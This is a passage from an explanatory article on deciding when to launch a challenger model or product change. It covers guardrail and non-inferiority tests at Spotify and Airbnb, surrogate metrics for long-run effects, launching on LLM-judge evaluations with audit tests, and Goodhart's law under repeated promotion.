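In one example, a team wants people to listen to more music. Minutes of music are the success metric, and minutes of podcasts are the guardrail, in case the extra music merely replaces podcasts. The platform also checks for a significant fall in either metric and a significant rise in the share of users whose app crashes.

The third condition can block a launch that the second would allow. Suppose the margin for podcast listening is a 1% loss, and the confidence interval runs from a 0.8% loss to a 0.2% loss. The whole interval is within the margin, so the challenger passes the non-inferiority test. But podcast listening has almost certainly fallen, and the challenger fails the third condition if the evidence of that fall meets Spotify's stricter threshold for this condition.

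The choice of metrics can change the launch decision. On less common queries, Target's new search model significantly raised conversion but significantly lowered the click-through rate. Under Spotify's rule, a company that monitored both metrics on those queries would have been advised not to launch the model.

Some changes have no success metric because nobody expects them to improve anything for users. Spotify allows teams to launch infrastructure changes on a neutral result, provided the test was large enough to be informative. A company could also use this approach to replace its champion with a cheaper model of similar quality. It would need evidence that the replacement was not much worse, and would launch it to save money.

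### Correcting for several metrics

Each extra success metric gives a challenger that is no better than the current model another chance to pass the test. If a team tests four unrelated success metrics and allows each a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement by luck is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Spotify divides the 5% among the success metrics, so each of the four has a threshold of 1.25%.

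Guardrails need no such correction, because the challenger has to pass all of them. Suppose it reduces podcast listening by exactly the margin, so that it has a 5% chance of passing the podcast test by luck. Its chance of passing all the guardrails then can't be higher than 5%, however many the team adds.

Adding guardrails makes a team more likely to reject a good challenger. If a challenger is harmless and each of five independent guardrail tests has the usual 80% power, it passes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With ten guardrails, the figure falls to 11%. The problem is less severe if the guardrails tend to move together.

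The remedy is to correct the false-negative rate, which is the chance of rejecting a challenger that deserves to pass. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the rate that the company will accept for the whole decision, β, by the number of guardrails, G:

power of each guardrail test = 1 − β/G

For a false-negative rate of 20% and five guardrails, each test needs 96% power. A harmless challenger then has a 4% chance of failing each test. Even if the failures never coincided, these chances would add up to 20%, so the challenger passes all five tests at least 80% of the time. When the rule also requires an improvement in a success metric, the team divides the 20% by G + 1, here six, and each test needs about 96.7% power. The third and fourth conditions can also reject a good challenger, but Spotify's post of the same name reports that they have a negligible effect on the correction at the thresholds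 Spotify commonly uses.

This correction requires a larger sample. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, raising the power from 80% to 96.7% takes about twice as many users. A team can offset some of that increase with CUPED, a method that uses data from before the experiment to remove differences between users that have nothing to do with the change. Rydberg estimates that such methods can cut the required sample by about half.

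### Evidence of harm and evidence of safety

A team can also test a guardrail with an inferiority test, which the challenger passes unless it is significantly worse than the champion. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the challenger, which passes only if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes the two tests as philosophical opposites.

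They differ most when the sample is small. Suppose one challenger reduces sales by 2% and another has no effect, and the company has set a margin of 1%. In a small test, the standard error of the change in sales is 2 percentage points. In a test with 25 times as many users, it is 0.4 points. With both kinds of test at the 5% level, the challengers pass this often:

| Test | Harmful challenger, small sample | Harmless challenger, small sample | Harmful challenger, large sample | Harmless challenger, large sample |
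|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferiority | 74% | 95% | under 0.1% | 95% |
| Non-inferiority | 2% | 13% | under 0.1% | 80% |

In the small sample, the inferiority test blocks a challenger only if sales appear to fall by more than 3.3%, so it misses most real losses of 2%. The non-inferiority test blocks most harmless challengers, because a challenger passes only if it appears to raise sales by at least 2.3%. With enough users, both tests stop the harmful challenger and let most harmless ones through.

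An inferiority test therefore gives a team an incentive to run too small an experiment, because the team is less likely to find harm with less data. With a non-inferiority test, the team needs more data to launch. Schultzberg still thinks inferiority tests are a reasonable start, since they require no margin and no increase in the planned sample, and a weak guardrail is better than none. He reports that Spotify's teams often start with them and that almost all have moved to non-inferiority tests within a year.

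### Who chooses the margin

At Spotify, the experimenter sets the non-inferiority margin, which is how much of one metric the company will risk to improve another. Schultzberg gives the example of an online grocer that adds an express checkout with a short list of items. More people may complete a purchase, but each may spend less. If the grocer sets a margin of 1% on the average purchase, it is willing to launch even if the true loss is just under 1%.

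The right margin depends on how much the company values each metric, so statistics can't determine it. Schultzberg thinks the main advantage of non-inferiority tests is that they make teams discuss the trade-off before they know the result.

The team that chooses the margin has an interest in making it wide, because it can finish the test sooner by declaring that it would tolerate a larger loss. Halving the margin quadruples the number of users a test needs, just as halving the effect to be detected does. The margin also applies to each launch separately, so small permitted losses can add up over many launches.

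Spotify limits this freedom where teams share part of the product. In one year, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on its mobile home screen. According to the *guardrail metric* entry in Spotify's glossary, the company defines the required guardrails for the shared screen as a whole. Rydberg adds that every experiment on the platform has to monitor certain company-wide metrics, such as app stability, as well as metrics specific to the feature. A team that wants more clicks on its own row of albums therefore also has to consider the effect on the rest of the screen.

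### Airbnb's guardrails

Airbnb built its guardrail system to deal with the same conflict between teams. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) summarizes an account of the system by Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist at Airbnb. One team might work on fraud and another on bookings, and neither could easily see what its changes did to the other's metrics. If an experiment fails any of three checks, the system refers it to the affected teams.

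The impact guardrail flags any metric that falls by more than a threshold, t. The power guardrail requires the standard error to be less than a set fraction of t, for example 0.8t, so a team can't pass by ending the experiment before it has enough data. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, a third guardrail flags any statistically significant fall, however small.

These checks are looser than a non-inferiority test with a margin of t. Suppose the standard error is 0.8t and a challenger's true loss is exactly t. The measured loss is as likely to be below t as above it, so the challenger passes the impact guardrail about half the time, whereas it would pass a non-inferiority test 5% of the time. About one harmless challenger in ten would also fail the impact guardrail by chance. A fraction lower than 0.8 would make these false alarms rarer and detect more of the losses larger than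 t, but experiments would take longer, and a challenger with a true loss of exactly t would still pass half the time.

Airbnb can also vary t with the share of users in the experiment. With the same t, a test on a small share would have to run much longer to reach the required standard error, so Airbnb can set a higher threshold for it. This keeps experiments to a similar length but lets larger losses through in the smaller tests.

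The system flags about 25 experiments a month for review, and the teams then stop about five of them. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* puts the total at thousands of experiments a month, so the system flags only a small fraction.

Airbnb has a separate system for failures that need a faster response. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* (Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues) describes near real-time results that cover the first 24 hours of an experiment, long enough to catch major faults. Experimenters then switch to slower but more comprehensive results.

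### Checking the experiment itself

Launch rules assume that the two groups are comparable. Microsoft checks the number of users in each group for a sample-ratio mismatch, a departure from the planned split. Whether chance could explain a departure depends on the number of users as well as the percentages. If a company plans an even split of 10,000 users and records 5,020 in one group and 4,980 in the other, chance easily explains the gap. With a million users, the same percentages would mean groups of 502,000 and 498,000, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 experiments.

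Microsoft's platform hides the results of an experiment until it passes a check for sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* gives the threshold as a p-value of 0.0005, which is low enough that chance alone will rarely trigger an alarm. About 6% of the company's experiments fail the check.

The missing users are often those most affected by the change. An MSN team increased the number of cards in a rotating image display from 12 to 16, expecting people to use it more. The first results showed that people used it less, but they also came with a mismatch warning. Some people in the treatment group had used the display so much that a filter wrongly classified them as bots and removed them. When the team restored them to the data, engagement was significantly higher with 16 cards.

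Mismatches can also arise in the analysis. Suppose a shop adds a coupon field to its checkout page and analyses only the people who saw the field. Nobody in the control group could have seen it, so the analysis has no control users to compare them with. The shop should instead include everyone in either group who reached the checkout page. At LinkedIn, about 10% of experiments that analysed only selected users used to have a mismatch.

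An A/A test checks the platform as a whole by giving both groups the same version. At the 5% level, a given metric should then differ significantly in only about one test in twenty. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022), a review of A/B testing methods, describes A/A tests and mismatch checks as necessary before people can trust an automated platform.

Even a sound experiment can mislead a team that checks the results every morning and stops as soon as they are significant. The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single look at a time chosen in advance. Every extra look gives a challenger that is no better than the current model another chance to look better by luck. With five evenly spaced looks, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. KDnuggets' *A/B Testing Pitfalls* cites a finding by Optimizely, a testing-software company, that repeated looks can push the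 rate above 25%.

With a sequential test, a team can check the results before the experiment ends, but it needs stronger evidence to declare a difference. In one standard design with five looks, the difference has to exceed 2.41 standard errors at any look, instead of the usual 1.96, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. To keep 80% power, the team has to plan for about 23% more users, though it will often finish early if the effect is large. Other designs start with a very high threshold and lower it at later looks, which adds very little to the maximum sample but makes an early stop less likely.

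Early stopping is especially useful for guardrails, because a team with clear evidence of harm has little reason to keep exposing people to the challenger. Kohavi and Chen also use sequential testing to address false wins. Their procedure extends only some experiments, which reduces false positives and increases power with a small increase in running time.

The design of a sequential test has to match how the data arrive. A standard sequential test is designed for data in which new users join between looks, but an online service also keeps collecting data on the users it already has. A listener who has been in the experiment for two days at the first look may have been in it for nine by the second. Spotify named this the "peeking problem 2.0" in 2023 and published a series on sequential tests for such data.

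### When a guardrail fails

At Airbnb, about four in five of the experiments that the guardrails flag go ahead after discussion. PostHog describes one case in which a team stopped showing the house rules at checkout, and bookings rose but review ratings fell. Presumably some guests arrived to find rules they would not have accepted. The people responsible for bookings and for the quality of stays had to decide how many extra bookings would justify a lower rating.

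Spotify also treats its rule as a recommendation that does not suit every decision. Rydberg says that whether to launch a challenger that improves its main metric but fails a guardrail is a matter of judgement. He suggests asking how large the loss is, whether it will last, and whether the guardrail measures something users value or only a proxy for it. The MSN experiment with new tabs shows why these questions are useful, because an automatic rule would have rejected that change based on a misleading average.

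Rydberg writes that Spotify rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect a loss, but he also counts changes that failed to improve their target or whose benefit was too small to justify the added complexity. It is therefore unclear how often guardrails alone stop a launch.

Discretion in the launch decision also lets people reopen a trade-off that the margin was supposed to settle. Rydberg advises teams to define guardrails before the experiment, because people who wait for the results will explain away every loss. People can also explain away losses in a review meeting, where the team that built the challenger knows how much it stands to gain.

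The published error rates no longer apply once people override the rule. Under a non-inferiority test, a challenger whose true loss equals the margin passes 5% of the time. If reviewers then approved four in five of the challengers that failed, whatever their true loss, such a challenger would launch 81% of the time. Reviewers who can tell serious losses from minor ones will make this mistake less often. To find out how much less often, a company would have to record each override and later measure what happened to the metric.

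## Why a short test may not predict the long-run effect

Launch rules such as Spotify's and Airbnb's can only use what happens during the experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about judging long-term effects from short tests. Most experiments last two weeks or less. The companies care more about quarterly and yearly results, such as how many people still use the service after six months, but they can't wait six months for each of the thousands of experiments they run each year.

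Companies judge short tests by a surrogate, which is a quick measurement used in place of a more important outcome that is slower or more expensive to measure. A search company counts queries over a fortnight because it can't yet know how many users it will have next year. A lender that looks at missed payments after three months, or a chatbot company that looks at users' ratings of answers, also relies on a surrogate.

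Measuring retention during the test does not solve the problem, because retention responds slowly. On social media, the experts estimate that a ranking change takes around a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches 28% of that size by day 14 and averages only about 15% over a two-week test. A challenger that would eventually raise daily use by 1% therefore shows a gain of about 0.15%, and detecting that takes more than 40 times as many users as detecting 1%.

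### Worse search results, more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave the treatment group very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged its progress by its share of all web searches and its revenue per search. A rule that promoted any version that raised queries and revenue would have promoted the faulty one.

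Searches and ad clicks both rose because the search engine had got worse. People who didn't find an answer had to search again, and they clicked on ads more often because the ads looked more useful beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better criterion, they broke the month's queries into three factors:

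queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. More queries per session may mean people are struggling, and fewer may mean they have given up. The measure to raise is sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. Microsoft made it a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion.

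Bing has also run an experiment in which it deliberately made its search results less relevant. Sigerson and colleagues recount that users put more effort into refining their queries but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely, though. With most metrics, a longer test gives a narrower confidence interval because more users arrive. With sessions per user, the interval for the percentage change barely narrowed over 31 days, because the gap between light and heavy users widened almost fast enough to cancel the benefit of the larger sample. To get a more precise answer, a team has to put more users into the test each day. A small team may not have enough users to do this, and will be tempted to decide on clicks instead.

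### Users who learn to ignore ads

People gradually look less at the ads on a search page if the ads are poor, and more if they are good. Google's researchers call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness. Suppose a challenger shows more ads and clicks rise by 5% at once, but after some months users are 7% less likely to click on any given ad. Clicks end up at 1.05 × 0.93 = 0.977 of their old level, a loss of about 2.3%, although a short test would have measured a gain close to 5%.

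Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, had to separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing different ads in order to measure it. Running a long A/B test and watching the gap between the groups didn't work, because the immediate effect is usually much larger and shifts with the seasons and with other changes to Google's systems.

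Researchers measured the long-run effect by giving one group the champion and the other the challenger for several months, then giving both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked on ads must have come from what they saw before.

That design gives no result until the treatment ends, so the researchers added a daily comparison. Each day a fresh random sample of users gets the challenger for that day only, having seen the champion almost all the rest of the time. These users see the same kind of ads that day as the people who have had the challenger for weeks, so the difference in their click rates shows how much the long-exposed group has learned so far. (Google assigned cookies, which identify a browser rather than a person.)

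After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along an exponential curve, at about the same rate. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) attributes this shift to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads linked to. The paper also presents a model that predicts the long-term effect from measurements available in a short test, and Google used the model as a criterion for later experiments.

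Each study usually took about three months, so the model is based on few data points. It also did not cover changes to the page's appearance, which the team found much harder to predict. Google still acted on the findings and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they work for Google's ads group and the post gives no revenue figures.

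### How often the direction reverses

Most of the workshop's experts thought short-run gains rarely become long-run losses, and suspected that published accounts make such reversals look more common than they are because reversals are interesting. Kohavi and colleagues could not find one Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a change.

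Effects that reverse over time are the exception, and they are concentrated in a few areas. Some games charge players so aggressively that revenue rises and then falls as players leave. The effects of changing prices or the quality of what people see can also reverse. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook did the opposite for a random group of users by removing the penalties for clickbait and similar material from its ranking formula. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active on most metrics, but after two years they were less active than other users.

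The record may also understate how often losses turn into gains, because companies tend to stop tests that start badly. Kohavi and colleagues see little value in extending an experiment that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks, but a company that follows this advice would not see an early loss turn into a gain, as happened at YouTube.

### Surrogates across users and across experiments

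Statisticians define a good surrogate at two levels. The definition for users within one experiment goes back to Ross Prentice's work on clinical trials in 1989. Once you know a user's surrogate value, knowing which model the user had must tell you nothing more about the long-run outcome. If the surrogate is visits in the first two weeks, then

P(stays six months | visits, model) = P(stays six months | visits)

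Two people who made the same number of visits have to be equally likely to stay, whichever model served them.

A surrogate can be judged across experiments by whether changes that raise it also tend to raise the outcome. A company could plot one point for each past experiment, with the effect on two-week visits on one axis and the effect on six-month retention on the other. Visits are a good surrogate in this sense if the points lie close to a rising line.

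*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that a short-term metric can account for the whole long-run effect within each experiment without predicting that effect across experiments, and that the reverse is also possible. Suppose every change to a video service affects loyalty only through viewing time, but an extra hour gained through better recommendations raises loyalty and an extra hour gained through autoplay lowers it. Within each experiment, viewing time accounts for the whole effect on loyalty. But if half the experiments are of each kind, a rise in viewing time doesn't indicate whether loyalty rose or fell. Conversely, the effects on viewing time and loyalty could match exactly in every experiment even if each user's viewing time was too noisy to account for that user's loyalty. A launch decision depends on the relationship across experiments, because the company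 is using the effect on one metric to predict the effect on another.

In the surrogate paradox, a challenger improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Suppose 90 of every 100 users are regulars who will stay regardless, and 10 are occasional visitors. The challenger gets each regular to watch one more minute a day and each occasional visitor to watch five minutes less, so total viewing rises by 40 minutes a day. If each lost minute makes an occasional visitor two percentage points less likely to stay, the service can expect to lose one more user in every hundred. This happens even though more viewing never makes anyone less likely to stay and the challenger affects retention only through viewing time. Average viewing rises while retention falls because the extra minutes come from regulars, who would have stayed anyway, while the occasional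 visitors, who are less likely to stay when they watch less, lose minutes.

### The surrogate index

One quick metric will rarely capture everything that affects the long run. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore proposed in 2019 to combine many of them into a surrogate index, which is the long-run outcome one would predict from a user's short-run behaviour and background:

index = E[long-run outcome | short-run metrics, background]

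The company estimates this relationship from past users whose long-run outcomes it knows. It then calculates the index for every user in a new experiment and compares the two groups' averages.

Suppose past records show that 80% of people who visited on at least five days in their first fortnight were still users after six months, compared with 50% of those who visited on fewer days. If the challenger moves 3% of all users from the lower group to the higher one, the index rises by 0.03 × 30, or 0.9 percentage points.

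*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this calculation. Assignment in the experiment must be as good as random, which an A/B test ensures. The short-run metrics must satisfy Prentice's condition, and they must have the same relationship to the outcome in the past data as in the experiment.

Prentice's condition is hard to satisfy because frequent visitors differ from other people in ways unrelated to the service. Some have more free time, which makes them more likely both to visit now and to still be visiting in six months. If free time explains half of the 30-point gap, the true gain is 0.45 points rather than 0.9. Adding metrics to the index makes it less likely to miss part of the challenger's effect, but can't remove this bias. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the same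 point, and warns that the bias can lead to more engagement now and lower retention later.

The evidence on how well such indices work is mixed. After the first month of an experiment described in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing which customers to target based on their revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing policy. At the music service Pandora, researchers checked predictions from non-experimental data against the results of a 21-month advertising experiment. Several methods gave biased estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

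Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a larger scale at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. For 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, they predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same metric. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on these predictions, 79% were also significant improvements on the full 63 days of data. The launches would have included 65% of all the changes that were significant improvements over 63 days, and none that were significantly harmful.

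Two-week tests miss a third of the good changes, but they leave room for up to four times as many experiments as two-month tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need only about 53% more experiments to make the same gains, if the additional ideas were as good as the old ones.

They also report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That seems too high, since 86.5% of the two-week results and 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so the methods must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases. The comparison also favours the surrogate because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average it has to predict. 63 days is also too short to show a reversal like the one Facebook saw after two years.

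Participants in the workshop generally preferred a simple surrogate, often just the short-run value of the metric they cared about, to an elaborate index. When an index moves, the people who approve a launch want to know why, and they stop trusting a number that nobody can explain. The short-run value fails as a surrogate for rare events such as travel bookings, so a company has to look for earlier signs of intent.

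### Learning from past experiments

A company can avoid the free-time problem by comparing past experiments instead of users. For each experiment, it measures the randomised effect on both a quick metric, or proxy, and the long-run outcome. It then chooses the proxies whose effects best predict the long-run ones. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google, 2024) develops a way to do this that allows for noise in both measurements. Sigerson and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that the short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-run effect.

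Noise matters because the metric with the closest link to the outcome may be too erratic to use. The correlation between a proxy's measured effect and the true long-run effect is

correlation of the true effects × √(share of the measured variance that is real)

The best proxy for the long-run outcome depends on the size of the test. Suppose the true effects on clicks have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and 90% of the measured variation in clicks is real. The true effects on sessions have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, but only 20% of their measured variation is real. Clicks score 0.5 × √0.9 = 0.47 and sessions 0.8 × √0.2 = 0.36, so clicks are the better guide. With ten times as many users in each test, the noise variance falls to a tenth, and sessions become the better guide, with a score of 0.68 against 0.50 for clicks.

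This approach needs a large and representative collection of long experiments, which few companies have. It also assumes that the next change will behave like the earlier ones. Experiments on button layouts may be of little use for predicting the long-run effect of a new kind of model.

### Launching on offline evaluation alone

Many teams that build products on large language models have an even quicker surrogate, an offline evaluation in which another model judges sample answers. Schultzberg asks when a team could safely launch on the judge's score and skip the A/B test.

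His running example is a customer support agent. The offline evaluation measures the share of sample replies that resolve the customer's problem according to policy. The online outcome is the share of customers whose problem is really resolved, without a transfer to a person or another request within seven days. The team has records of 200 past changes, each with an offline effect and an A/B result.

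Schultzberg's rule sorts each new change into one of three groups by its offline result:

- Ship it if the probability that it does not improve the online outcome is at most 10%.
- Kill it if the probability that it does improve the outcome is at most 10%.
- Send it to an A/B test otherwise.

To get these probabilities, he assumes that the true offline and online effects of different changes follow a joint normal distribution. In his example, the average change improves the offline score by 0.5 percentage points and the online outcome by 0.05 points. The predicted online effect is

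0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5)

The slope of 0.093 is the covariance between the true offline and online effects (0.465) divided by the total variance of the measured offline effects (5, of which 4 is real and 1 is noise). A noisier evaluation has a flatter slope, so a launch requires a larger offline gain to justify it. For an offline gain of 2.94 points, the formula predicts an online gain of 0.277 points, with a standard deviation of 0.216. Zero is 1.28 standard deviations below the prediction, which leaves a 10% chance that the change does not help. That makes 2.94 points the threshold for shipping a change, and the threshold for abandoning one is an offline loss of 3.02 points.

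In this example, the true offline effects explain 60% of the variance in the true online effects, which is a strong relationship. But only 14% of changes can be shipped and 6% rejected on offline results alone, so four in five still need an A/B test. If the offline effects explained 30% of the variance, fewer than 3% of changes could ship without a test.

A team that looks at its own records will probably see a weaker relationship than the true one. In the example, 80% of the variance in the measured offline effects is real, as is 50% of the variance in the A/B results. The squared correlation in the records will therefore come out at around

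0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team might abandon a useful evaluation because of noise in its experiments. Schultzberg corrects for this noise by subtracting the known amount from the variances before calculating the correlation.

The correction can also make an evaluation look too good. It assumes that the offline and online errors are unrelated, which may be false if the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures. In simulations where the true value was 0.60 and the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected figure was 0.98. Combining records of different kinds of change can also make an evaluation look too good. If model replacements tend to raise both the offline score and the online result, and prompt edits tend to lower both, the combined records can show a squared correlation of 0.81 even though the offline score doesn't predict the online result within either group.

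A biased judge can reverse the result. Suppose 63% of the champion's answers are good and 65% of the challenger's are. The judge correctly passes 90% of the champion's good answers and wrongly passes 5% of its bad ones, so the champion scores 58.55%. If the judge were equally accurate on the challenger's answers, the challenger would score 60.25%. But if an unfamiliar style makes the judge pass only 87% of the challenger's good answers, the challenger scores 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35%, or 58.3%, which is 0.25 points below the champion even though the challenger is actually 2 points better.

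Testing more answers would make the figure more precise without correcting its error. People have to label samples from both versions so that the team can measure the judge's accuracy on each. This matters most when the challenger is a different model, since language models are known to favour text they wrote.

Schultzberg tried his method on headline tests from the news site Upworthy, using one change from each of 183 tests. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was whether people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variance in the effects on clicks. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a headline without an A/B test, so every change had to go to a test.

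This is weak evidence about offline evaluations in general, because a headline that tells readers everything may give them less reason to click. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. The 183 changes covered ten kinds of headline edit, with at most 27 examples of each, too few to tell whether the ratings worked for some kinds and not others. Still, the case shows that a precise score can be useless for a launch decision, and that the rule then defaults to testing.

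### Audit experiments

If a team launches the changes with the best offline scores without A/B testing them, it will have no online results for those changes to show whether the scores have stopped predicting real improvement. Lenders have a similar problem, but they lack repayment data for the applicants they reject, whereas the team lacks test results for the changes it launches.

Schultzberg simulated what happens when high offline scores stop predicting customer benefit, because changes with large offline gains raise the judge's score without helping customers. The simulated team considers 150 changes in each period and ships about 19 of them without a test. After the breakdown, 31% of the shipped changes fail to help, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. The remaining A/B tests mostly cover changes with moderate scores, where the relationship between scores and customer benefit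 has changed little, and a statistical alarm based on those tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that would otherwise ship untested. Because the sample is random, the results of these audits are representative of all the changes shipped under the rule. When the simulated team audited 40% of such changes, the alarm went off in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the breakdown, and the team went back to testing everything. The number of unhelpful changes shipped after the breakdown fell from 59 to 23 per run.

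An audit does not have to delay a launch, because the team can release the change and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. Auditing a smaller share of changes would require fewer tests but take longer to reveal a problem, and Schultzberg leaves open what share is best. A team that ships few changes on offline evidence would have to audit most of them to learn anything, so it would avoid hardly any tests.

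### From a small test to everyone

A correctly measured test result can still differ from the effect of a full launch, because the launch changes the conditions of the test. Most simply, the challenger stops being new. Some users try a new feature out of curiosity, which inflates its early results, and others are slowed down by a change until they get used to it. At Pinterest, a new notification badge initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later settled at 2.5%.

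Analysts can check for novelty effects by looking only at new users, who have no old habits, or by leaving out the first week. They also need to avoid mistaking noise for a trend. The standard error after one day is about 4.6 times as large as it will be after 21 days, so a challenger with no effect often shows a large gain or loss at first, which then shrinks towards zero. Kohavi and colleagues found that most of the novelty effects their teams suspected were this kind of statistical artefact.

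Users also carry their experience from one test into the next. After a 47-day experiment on Bing ended, the two groups continued to behave differently for about three weeks. In another case, a fault gave one group a very bad experience, and that group had not fully recovered three months later. If a company reuses the same groups, it may attribute an effect of the last challenger to the next one. To avoid this, Microsoft reassigns users to groups for each experiment.

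A second source of error is interference, where one user's model affects another user's outcome. The standard analysis of an A/B test assumes this doesn't happen. Suppose a travel site always sells out its 100 rooms for a certain night, and a challenger leads people to book sooner. If the test splits users evenly, the challenger's group might book 60 rooms and leave 40 for the champion's group. The test would show a 50% gain, but a full launch wouldn't increase sales because the site already sells all 100 rooms.

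Interference can also hide a gain. If a challenger encourages people to message their friends, some friends in the control group will reply, which raises activity in both groups and narrows the gap between them. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that tests that randomise users also can't capture how advertisers react to a change, because the same advertisers deal with both groups. A company can reduce interference by assigning each city or circle of friends to a single model, but it then has far fewer units to compare and a larger standard error.

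Recommendation models can also interfere with each other through their training data. They often retrain on recent logs, and during a test the champion and the challenger may both learn from the same pool. Suppose the champion, with 95% of traffic, regularly shows a few new films, which produces data on who likes them, while the challenger shows only films with a proven audience. The challenger learns from the champion's logs which new films are popular, without having to recommend untested ones itself. It may win the test for that reason, but after it replaces the champion, no model collects the data it depended on. A challenger that explores more than the champion is at a disadvantage, because its failed recommendations lower only its own results, while both models learn from the data.

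To keep the models from learning from each other's logs, a company can train each one only on the logs of its own group. The challenger group is usually small, however. If it receives 5% of the traffic and the champion receives the rest, the challenger has only a nineteenth as much data to learn from. A fairer comparison uses two groups of equal size and trains a separate copy of each model on its own group's logs. Both copies still have less data than they would after a full launch, so the comparison can be wrong if one model needs more data than the other to do well.

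## What repeated promotion does to a metric

A company that keeps promoting whichever model does best on a metric is optimising that metric, even if nobody trains a model on it. Suppose a music service trains ten challengers a month to predict which songs people will finish, and they differ only in their settings and random seeds. The company promotes the one whose users listen longest, and its engineers build the next ten by varying the winner. After two years, total listening time will probably have risen even though it appears nowhere in the training data, just as hens lay more eggs after many generations of breeding only from the best layers.

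Repeated promotion is a form of what Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call selection pressure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic case, someone admits only states of a system that score above a threshold on some metric. They mention evolution as another important case, because each generation descends from the survivors of the last. Repeated promotion combines the two, since a launch rule sets the threshold and each champion is the starting point for new challengers. Selection favours whatever tends to accompany a high score, including luck and side effects as well as real improvement.

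### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten Goodhart's law to say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants by what breaks the link between the metric and the goal.

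In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the model with the highest score also selects for error. A challenger may win with a 3% gain in sales partly because it is better and partly because its group happened to include more big spenders. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. The goal still improves on average, but by less than the metric.

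In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held over the range seen so far breaks down outside it. A news app's records may show that people who get more notifications stay longer, but the records cover only versions that sent up to five a week. Ten promotions later, the champion sends twenty a week and people switch notifications off. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation goes further.

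Causal Goodhart occurs when the metric and the goal are correlated but raising the metric does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so length is correlated with quality. A company that uses a metric that rewards length to decide which chatbots to promote will get longer answers that are no better.

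In adversarial Goodhart, people exploit a metric to serve their own goals. If a company pays a bonus for each promoted challenger, a team can earn it by drawing clicks away from another team's part of the page. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. People outside the company can exploit a metric too. For example, sellers on an online marketplace may rewrite their listings to suit the current ranking model.

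The damage the errors do depends on how large they can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores can be misleading, and among them a higher score can even go with a lower value of the goal. For example, the bug at Bing raised revenue per user by more than 30%. Few real improvements are anywhere near that large, so a team that promoted the biggest revenue gain among a year's experiments might well have promoted the bug.

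### The winner's curse

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the true effects of a company's challengers are normally distributed around zero with variance σ², and each test adds normal noise with variance s². The expected true effect of a challenger is then

expected true effect = measured effect × σ² / (σ² + s²)

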